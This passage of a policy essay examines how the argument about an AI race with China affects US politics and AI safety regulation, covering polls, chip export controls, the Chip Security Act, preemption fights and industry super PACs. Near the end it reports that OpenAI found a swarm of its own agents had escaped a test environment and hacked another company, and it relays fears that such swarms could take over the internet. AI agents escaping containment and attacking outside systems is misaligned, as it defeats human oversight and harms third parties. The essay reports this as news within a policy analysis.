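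The agreement about China may also be weakening. According to a round-up of polls by Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military intervention, the share of Americans with a favourable view of China rose by 19 points in Gallup's polls between 2023 and 2026, though 61% still had an unfavourable view. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that a majority now prefers friendly cooperation with China. Republicans remain more hawkish than Democrats, although their views have softened too. If the parties come to disagree more about China again, a president's warning might divide them as it did in 2019.

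A nonpartisan expert was the safest messenger in both experiments. That fits what happened in the Southern statehouse, where the veterans' caucus staffer won cosponsors and the lobbyist didn't.

### An early test of messages about an AI arms race

Neither experiment tells us what happens when people hear about China and AI together. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried this in 2018, in a survey of 2,000 Americans that GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. (GovAI is a research group that studies how to govern AI.) Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A quarter of them read nothing more. The rest read one of three messages:

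- **Nationalist:** some American leaders wanted the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China. A leaked official memo warned that China was on course to get there first.
- **War risk:** a race could push both countries to deploy military AI that they did not understand or could not control. Elon Musk warned that it could cause a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** the text was the same as in the war-risk message, but it ended with Stephen Hawking, who warned of the dangers to civilisation and said that AI could also be used for the good of the world.

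People then said whether they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". The table combines strong and moderate agreement from GovAI's *Appendix B*.

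| Message | People | Agreed with investing in military AI | Agreed with cooperating with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the opening | 510 | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| War risk | 493 | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 51.2% |

The messages had little effect. Every difference from the control group was smaller than about six points, a gap that sampling error alone could produce between groups of this size. The nationalist message, which is close to the race version of the China argument, didn't increase support for military AI.

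GovAI does report that the war-risk message lowered agreement with investing in military AI by 27%. This is probably a drop in the average score on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, not in the share of people who agreed, which fell by only about three percentage points. The share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. This was the only clear effect among six comparisons. If none of the messages had done anything, there would still have been roughly a one in four chance of at least one result like it.

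The common-humanity message had no such effect, although it differed from the war-risk message only in its quotation. It is the closest of the three messages to the shared-danger frame, so the result is mildly discouraging for advocates who prefer that frame. The difference in effect may be due to chance, or people may have reacted to Musk's mention of world war.

The control group had also read about an arms race with China, so everyone in the experiment answered with the rivalry in mind. One sentence may have been enough to make people think about China, so the nationalist message had little to add. Few Americans in 2018 had also used anything like ChatGPT. I wouldn't put much weight on the results for 2026, but it is still useful to know that people's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of -0.05). Wanting to keep up with China militarily did not make them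 noticeably less willing to cooperate with it.

### Why polls on the race seem to disagree

A legislator can find a poll to support nearly any view of what voters think about the race with China. In the spring of 2025, the think tank RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans on how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a "resounding yes" on whether the country must win. But according to Roll Call, 37% rated American leadership in developing and using AI as "critical", so the majority in RAND's title must include people who chose a milder answer.

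The Pew Research Center asked a similar question in June 2026: how important it was for the United States "to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence (AI)". The answers were:

- Extremely important: 22%
- Very important: 21%
- Somewhat important: 34%
- Not too important: 13%
- Not at all important: 9%

A supporter of the race could accurately report that 77% of Americans think leadership is at least somewhat important, and a sceptic could just as accurately report that 56% think it is somewhat important at most. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* gives the figure for the top two answers, 43%, near the beginning.

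It is easy to say that your country should lead, and neither question mentioned anything that people would have to give up for it. The polling firm Change Research asked 1,741 registered voters about that tradeoff in February 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that they consistently chose rules on AI even if America might lose its lead.

This is the most encouraging poll here for the advocate because it tests the attack the member fears. But a possible loss of the lead is a fairly mild way to describe the downside. An opponent's advertisement would more likely show Chinese soldiers with better AI than American soldiers have, and voters might respond to that quite differently. Respondents also hadn't spent two months hearing a campaign repeat the attack.

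Most people want America to lead in AI and also want AI to be safe. Polls seem to conflict because some make people choose between the two and others don't. A member who is shown a poll should check which kind it is.

In a December 2025 experiment that didn't mention the AI race, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) made 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, choose between pairs of proposed rules. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was especially strong in the United States, Britain and Germany. People in China leaned the same way, but not by enough to rule out chance.

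Left-right ideology made no difference to which kinds of rules people preferred, which should help anyone trying to build a coalition across parties. Americans also had no clear preference between national and international rules. But the experiment didn't vary whether people heard about a rival, so it doesn't show whether they would still support safety if reminded of China. People were also thinking about AI in workplaces, policing and war, so someone who chose safety may have been worried about losing a job or about police surveillance, rather than about an AI that nobody could control. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by Roll Call, 80% of people were concerned about AI and 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities.

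Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Members of Congress and many of the people they talk to fit that description. A member who judges public opinion by the people around him may therefore underestimate how many voters would back safety tests.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the midterms. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026, 20% thought Republicans would handle it well, 19% thought Democrats would, and 33% thought neither would. The China argument could change that. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that national security and energy are traditionally Republican issues. He thought talk of a race could motivate Republicans and make data centres easier for them to accept.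 If a Democrat helps turn AI into a national security issue, Republicans may therefore get the credit.

But Cassino doubted that the argument would persuade voters to accept higher energy bills. He pointed to the war in Iran, where politicians had also asked people to pay more for energy for the sake of national security, and said that "voters by and large aren't buying that".

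## Which AI policies the China argument supports

On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed a law to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. He presented it as a way to help the United States compete with China, and the White House expects it to allow more data centres (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026). The same morning, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was due before the Senate Banking Committee. Congress was considering several bills to tighten chip export controls (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

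A legislator can support all of these measures because he thinks the United States must not fall behind China. But the permitting law helps AI companies build faster, while the chip bills limit what their suppliers can sell. None of them would require anyone to check whether a model is dangerous, which is what the advocate wants.

### Seven policies and one premise

Suppose the member accepts a single premise, that the United States must not fall behind China in AI, and judges every proposal by it.

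| Policy | What the premise implies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Mostly supports | Chinese developers have less computing power, though Chinese chipmakers may gain the sales that American ones lose |
| Chip-location checks | Supports | Smuggling becomes easier to detect, so export controls work better |
| Security at AI laboratories | Supports | China could catch up by stealing a model |
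| Government testing | Neutral | A test shows what a model can do, not who is ahead, so much depends on how long it takes |
| Licensing before release | Opposes | Officials could hold back an American model while Chinese companies release theirs |
| A pause | Opposes, if only the United States pauses | China could use the time to catch up |
| A treaty | Opposes, unless each side can check on the other | The United States would fall behind if it complied and China cheated |

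The China argument supports policies that keep American technology away from China. It gives much less support to policies that would let a government stop a dangerous American model, and those matter most if the worry is losing control of AI.

The China argument could count for or against testing. A legislator who sees testing as paperwork that delays a release will oppose it. The advocate might do better to describe it as a way to learn what a Chinese spy would gain by stealing the model. But that argument supports testing only for dangerous abilities that a thief could use, and she also wants to know whether the model would act against its makers' wishes.

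The case against a pause assumes that China would keep developing AI. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology entrepreneur Graylin calls this assumption one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. Many supporters of a pause also don't want the United States to stop alone. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, mainly asks for a pause under an international treaty that China would also sign.

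A legislator who cares only about staying ahead of China has no reason to want a treaty unless he fears losing, so the case for a treaty needs a different premise. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, used the shared-danger frame in September 2026, when it argued that the US and Chinese governments should talk seriously about humans losing control of the most advanced models, despite their mistrust and fierce competition.

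### What the language of threat goes with

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found a similar pattern when they labelled passages from 25 texts with 30 codes and counted how often pairs of codes appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times, although it was only slightly more common overall than "regulation".

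Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two ways of treating AI as a security issue. Speakers who use the language of threat name an enemy, urge speed and justify exceptional measures, while those who use the language of risk look for the causes of possible harm and try to manage them, for example with safety margins and monitoring. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk because they think it leads to lasting policies that other countries can join.

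The counts are suggestive, but they come from a small set of texts that the researchers chose themselves. Some of these texts were bound to discuss armies and enemies. In a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, for instance, "militarization" made up 43.7% of the coded passages. The researchers didn't trace any text to the policy that resulted. They also had support from the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, where both work.

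They don't think naming a national threat always works against safety. A government that feared AI-aided biological weapons might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would protect people in other countries too. A government that mainly wanted to defeat a rival might put more money into the race and take less care. In their view, the outcome depends more on how a speaker describes the threat and which measures he chooses than on whom he wants to protect.

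### The chip controls of October 2022

The China argument's biggest policy success is probably the export controls that the Biden administration announced on 7 October 2022. They required a hard-to-get licence to sell advanced chips to buyers in China. Sheehan's *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022) explained that the controls largely deprived China of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called the policy a landmark in US-China relations.

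The controls also covered chipmaking equipment. They used the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States restrict goods made abroad with American technology. Without that rule, a Chinese company could have bought similar chips from a factory in Taiwan.

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes how the policy came about, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Two organisations outside the administration had worked on the idea. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where Chris McGuire led research, recommended export controls in its 2021 report. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan called for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment in reports they wrote at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank then led by Jason Matheny.

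By 2021 all five had joined the administration. They began to turn the idea into rules with support from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the policy.

Some of these people had links to work on AI risk. According to Transformer, Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and CSET received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The reporting shows only where these officials had worked and what they proposed. It doesn't show that they used fear of China to get chip controls they wanted as a way to prevent loss of control of AI. Most of them came to the issue through national security.

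The officials also didn't have to persuade Congress to pass anything. They used existing law and, as a former Commerce Department official put it, "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Members of both parties welcomed the move afterwards. An advocate can learn from this that a worked-out proposal and allies inside the government help, but she can't learn much about what would happen if she brought up China in her ten-minute meeting.

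In September 2022, Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The controls protected American technology, as in the security version of the argument, but he justified them with the race version.

### What the controls did for safety and for rivalry

The chip controls probably slowed Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said access to chips is his biggest barrier. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market to get around the rules, and the administration banned those too in October 2023. But Chinese companies still had stockpiled and smuggled chips, and DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025.

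Whether the chip controls made anyone safer depends on what American companies did with their lead. A company that is two years ahead can spend three months on extra tests and still be first, but it can also use that time to build a bigger model, and the controls didn't require it to run the tests. The controls may also have delayed some groups' access to dangerous AI capabilities, but nobody has measured how much they reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

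The effects on rivalry are easier to see. China responded by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. In May 2025 the Trump administration retaliated with controls on chip-design software, then lifted them in July after Beijing agreed to resume some rare-earth sales.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay, argues that people concerned about AI safety originally proposed controlling computing power to stop anyone from misusing AI, but that attention shifted to China around 2021 and 2022. The essay holds that the resulting policy blocked progress towards international safety rules and raised the risk of conflict over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

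Chip controls have not made talks with China impossible. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue on AI while the controls were still in force. But American officials had spent years trying to limit Chinese AI, which can't have made it easier to ask for Chinese help with testing.

### How the same rivalry loosened the controls

The Biden administration kept adding rules, and in its last days it issued the diffusion rule, which controlled sales of AI chips worldwide, partly to stop China from getting them through other countries. In May 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote "TO WIN THE AI RACE, THE BIDEN AI DIFFUSION RULE MUST GO". Five days later the Commerce Department announced it was withdrawing the rule.

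Sacks still worried about China, but given his definition of winning, he saw a rule that made American chips harder to buy as helping Chinese chipmakers. He applied similar reasoning to China itself, arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to make its own.

In 2025 the administration also banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, then allowed them again in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Around the end of the year it approved sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% cut, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. A few weeks earlier, Congress had dropped from the annual defence bill a proposal to give American buyers priority.

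Nvidia had an obvious financial reason to want these sales, and the government got a share of the money, but the argument for them still deserves an answer. Huang says that if Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei will have a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, replies in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) that China wants to make its own chips anyway, and would use American ones in the meantime while it kept building up its own industry.

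So far the looser rules don't seem to have led to many sales. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres was close to zero. Some Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries instead, and in November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop this.

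Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule also formally ended the diffusion rule, including its controls on exporting the weights of certain advanced models. This may have changed little in practice, because the administration had already said it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule. Still, protecting model weights is where the security version overlaps most with safety, and the November rule removed a control on weights while tightening controls on chips.

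### The bill to track chips

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips into China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would require a way to track the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, companies could attest to where their chips are, or the chips could signal their location. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached a banned user.

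Signals are the hardest of these methods to evade. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. On 30 November, it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Nvidia's chip-tracking technology.

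By then a scandal had given the bill momentum. Newspapers reported that Huang had had an affair with a former executive at one of Nvidia's customers, and that American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang said he had never believed she was a spy, and Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. Foster said the scandal had increased his colleagues' support for the bill. Fear of China was driving the bill all along, but the news reports may have sped it up more than another briefing would have.

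The annual defence bill offers a way to pass the Chip Security Act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate version included the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending measures would pass. As of 3 December, Congress had not passed them.

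If the United States and China ever agreed to limit the training of powerful models, inspectors would need to know where the chips were, so tracking could help with safety. Most of its supporters in Congress probably don't have this use in mind. Alexander calls location tags a key technology for monitoring a pause, as well as a way to stop smuggling.

The inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, however, not just where they were, and an American system wouldn't receive data from Chinese-made chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the bill wouldn't let anyone disable a smuggled chip either. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before operating.

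Many legislators would reject a licence for releasing an AI model as a burden on American companies, but fear of chip smuggling might lead them to require one for running the chips that models depend on. That would be a remarkable result for an advocate, but its effect on frontier AI risk would depend on how the government used the power. It might refuse a licence only to Chinese buyers and let every American company train whatever it liked.

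The bill's effect on US-China rivalry can only be predicted so far. On its own, the bill mostly enforces existing limits. But it is moving through Congress alongside the Match Act, which would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and Beijing will probably see the two as related.

### The case for staying ahead

Some people who take AI risk seriously want the United States to stay ahead of China as a goal in itself. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed an "entente strategy". As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to key chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI.

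This would reduce frontier AI risk only if the coalition got far enough ahead to slow down when its systems became dangerous. But its members would have to build quickly to gain that lead, and the proposal leaves open when they should stop. A legislator could easily vote for chip controls and data centres without ever supporting a slowdown. Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", according to the Cairo Review.

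Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more alarming case in "Situational Awareness", also in 2024. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI and warned that the free world might not survive. To beat China, he wanted America to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the essay as national securitisation. Most of the technical texts they studied instead presented AI as a danger to humanity.

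Both men had money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay. The fund invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Their arguments may still be right, but legislators who hear them should know about these financial interests.

### Alexander's arithmetic

Alexander accepts the premise of a race and argues that safety rules would barely affect it. He estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he says gives it a lead of one to two years. He then estimates the cost of rules such as those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He says these mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test their models for the ability to cause mass casualties and tell the government what they find.

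To estimate the cost of testing, he guessed the yearly budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work, METR ($5 million) and Apollo Research ($15 million). He assumed the same work would cost a large company $25 million. Training the next big model might cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add at most about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He added another 1% for future rules, such as outside audits and chip-location checks.

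If training costs 2% more, the same money buys a model about 2% smaller, so the tenfold lead falls to about 9.8-fold (10 ÷ 1.02). Alexander compares this with selling advanced chips to China, which he says could cut the American lead to about twofold, citing projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

If a tenfold lead equals 12 to 24 months and computing power grows at a steady rate, a twofold lead equals about 30% of that time, or about four to seven months, because two is about 30% of the way from one to ten on a logarithmic scale.

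| Scenario | Lead in computing power | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 10 times | 12 to 24 months |
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days less |
| Rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks less |
| Chip sales cut the lead to twofold | 2 times | 8 to 17 months less |

On these figures, selling the chips would shrink the US lead by about a hundred times as much as the safety rules would. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tenfold lead refers to all the computing power each country has, while the projection of about twofold refers only to what each would add in 2026, so the lead in total computing power would change more slowly. But even if Alexander overstated the effect of chip sales by a factor of ten, they would still reduce the lead much more than rules that added 2%.

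### Krishnan's reply

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but doubts that a budget shows the full burden of rules. He says Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but slows the company down by far more than that, because lawyers and compliance staff add meetings, approvals and caution to everyone else's work. Krishnan also thinks rules tend to grow, as they did for banks after 2008, and may discourage talented young researchers.

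Krishnan is right that the main harm would be delay, though the Facebook comparison only illustrates this and doesn't measure how much the lawyers slow anyone down. If new rules delayed every American model by a month, the country would lose a month of its lead, at least five times what it would lose from a 2% rise in costs. It would still be 11 to 23 months ahead. To shrink the lead as much as the chip sales in Alexander's scenario, the rules would have to delay American models by at least eight months.

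This assumes that the delays don't accumulate. If a company can train its next model while it tests the current one, each release comes only a month late. If it has to wait for the test results before it starts training, it falls another month behind with every model.

Alexander and Krishnan also disagree about China. Alexander thinks China is content to trail slightly in models while it focuses on using AI in factories, robots and weapons. He therefore worries more about laws like Colorado's, which places duties on schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI to make decisions. Krishnan replies that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, believes in superintelligence, and that the Chinese government can redirect money quickly if it changes its mind.

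Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, have taken up the same questions. *Are the US and China really in an AI race* (June 2026) discussed why the two countries had taken different approaches to AI, and *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (September 2026) considered runaway AI, regulation and the rivalry together. Kyle Chan, who took part in both, told Transformer that Chinese developers were "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". His comment supports Alexander's view of what China is doing now, but it can't rule out the change of course that worries Krishnan.

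Krishnan sets out five uncertainties, including how fast AI will improve and how soon China could catch up. If each had four possible outcomes, there would be 1,024 possible futures, and safety rules would help in some and hurt in others. He thinks every month could matter if AI systems begin to improve themselves and the race is close. An untested model would also be most dangerous in that future, so a month could matter more both for staying ahead of China and for testing.

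Krishnan and the advocate differ little on actual bills. Krishnan supports testing models before release and protecting whistleblowers, thinks chip embargoes are probably good, and says most current proposals don't yet seem to do the damage he fears. A member of Congress who read both could reasonably vote for the advocate's testing bill.

He would have more trouble with a law that let officials hold back a model that failed its tests. The rules on Alexander's list burden companies little, partly because they require companies to test and report but don't require them to stop. If a model failed badly and took a year to fix, the delay would use up between half and all of the American lead.

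## How the same argument is used against regulation and its advocates

Legislators voting on a testing bill are unlikely to work out how many days it would take off America's lead. An opponent can tell them in one sentence that the bill would slow American companies down while Chinese ones keep going, and there is some truth in this, because tests take time. The advocate's answer takes much longer, since she has to explain how large the lead is, how little of it the tests would use up, and how a company could lose control of a model it built.

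The race version of the China argument helps opponents of regulation because it treats delay as the danger, and almost any safety rule can be called a delay. Tests and licences have to be completed before a release, and even a duty to publish a safety policy takes up the time of people who could be building.

Opponents of regulation also need less from a legislator than its advocates do. Advocates have to persuade him to sponsor a bill and defend it. But most bills die because nobody acts on them, so a legislator who is unsure whether a bill would help China can let it fail by doing nothing.

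Technology companies used this argument before most legislators had heard of frontier AI. When the Senate questioned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about a scandal over users' data, he warned, according to Transformer, that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the notes he took into the hearing. If a senator suggested breaking up Facebook, he was to reply that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

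### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that was close to what the advocate wants. Transformer describes it as the first American proposal to make companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against AI safety regulation.

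The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. That objection did not concern China. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, so the warnings about China may still have influenced him, but opponents had also told him that the bill would hurt start-ups and people who publish their models freely.

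### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Opponents of regulation who win in California can still lose in New York, so many of them want preemption, a federal law or rule that blocks states from making their own. In March 2025, when the Trump administration sought ideas for its AI Action Plan, several companies linked their requests to international rivalry. The table draws on the filings that Abiri quotes.

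| Company | What it asked for | How it described the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A voluntary partnership with the federal government, and relief from state AI rules | A Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" |
| Google | Preemption of state laws on frontier models | A "global AI competition" that policy decisions will settle |
| Anthropic | Fewer barriers to deploying AI, more energy, and a government able to assess powerful models quickly | Chinese efforts to build powerful AI with both civilian and military uses |

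According to Transformer, OpenAI's filing mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including a request for looser copyright limits on training data. Anthropic used the rivalry partly to ask for something advocates also want, a government that can assess dangerous models, but it also made requests that would help companies move faster.

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Abiri notes that the moratorium's backers warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

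The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements on Facebook and television in 2025 about the race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort because she feared the moratorium would override state protections for children and artists. The margin exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea, since the moratorium was clearly going to fail by then and even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, a Republican Senate dropped the measure after being told that China would win without it.

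One reason may be that this time the opponents of state rules needed Congress to pass something, so they had to hold a majority together. Blackburn also gave her colleagues a different concern, which they could easily explain to voters, so she didn't have to win an argument about China.

The push for preemption continued in March 2026, when the White House published a framework that called for the federal government to override state AI laws. The nonprofit Build American AI urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*.

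### Political committees and paid videos

Build American AI belongs to the same network as Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes how the network divides work among its arms. Think Big supports Democrats, American Mission supports Republicans, and Build American AI runs advertisements about issues without having to disclose its donors. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

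Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the super PAC Leading the Future, said it wanted a national framework for AI that would increase American employment and win the race against China. But the super PAC planned to run ads about whatever mattered to local voters, even if the ads never mentioned AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

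The cryptocurrency industry had done the same in 2024. American Mission spent about $372,000 on one such advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it didn't explicitly mention AI but praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, but the advertisement also called him a "MAGA warrior", so we can't tell whether the reference to China helped him win any votes.

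The network spent the most on a race in New York, where it tried to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. Bores was the lead sponsor of the state's RAISE Act and had proposed independent safety tests for frontier models. Think Big spent more than $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 by about 39% to 35%.

Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives good reasons to doubt that his loss shows sponsoring a safety law is dangerous. Committees that favour AI safety spent well over twice as much to support Bores as Leading the Future spent to defeat him. His opponent, Micah Lasher, had the support of the district's retiring representative and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg.

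The advertisements against Bores also attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, not for helping China. China came up after the vote, when Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, said the network would support policymakers who make sure that "America wins the race against China". The network may have thought the argument would appeal more to politicians, or to Republicans in Texas, than to Democratic voters in Manhattan.

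Most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost in November, although it had reserved most of its money for candidates who were already likely to win, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. One of the losers was a Republican senator in South Carolina, whom two committees had backed with a combined $4.8 million, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

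The money's main effect may not show up in election results. Sacha Haworth runs the Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes the industry. She said the network was trying to scare legislators out of taking any political risk on AI safety. If she is right, the main effect would be bills that nobody introduces, which are very hard to count.

Advocates of regulation are also well funded. Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Several Republicans its network supported also lost.

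Both sides also pay influencers. According to Capelouto's Semafor article *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (2026), WIRED reported that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos casting China as a technological threat.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, has also paid for videos. One of them got 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 for everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026. These figures don't measure whether the videos changed viewers' opinions. In GovAI's 2018 experiment, a message about staying ahead of China didn't increase support for military AI, though a creator whom viewers already trust may persuade people more than a paragraph in a survey does.

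### September 2026

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to coordinate their pace of development. He also called for cooperation between countries. That July, OpenAI had discovered that a swarm of its own agents (AI systems that act on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for companies to coordinate their pace.

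Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, replied the next day, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us". On Monday President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He said a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. The Los Angeles Times reported these replies in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*.

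Johnson's reply works well against an American moratorium, but Amodei had asked for companies to coordinate and for governments to reach agreements with China, so that the United States wouldn't have to stop alone. The race version of the argument makes this difference easy to miss, because anyone who hears that a rule would slow America down can picture China continuing at full speed.

The administration's side also made arguments that didn't involve China. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, accused the companies of wanting permission to form a cartel. He said they were afraid of lawsuits if their products made a damaging cyberattack possible, and that any company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's approval.

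Not all Republicans agreed with Trump. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working with Democrats on a bill against AI's most catastrophic risks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed putting government auditors inside AI companies and creating a federal "kill switch" for emergencies. But Johnson had a great deal of control over which bills reached the House floor, so he could block these without a vote. According to the Los Angeles Times, it was far from clear that he would let one through.

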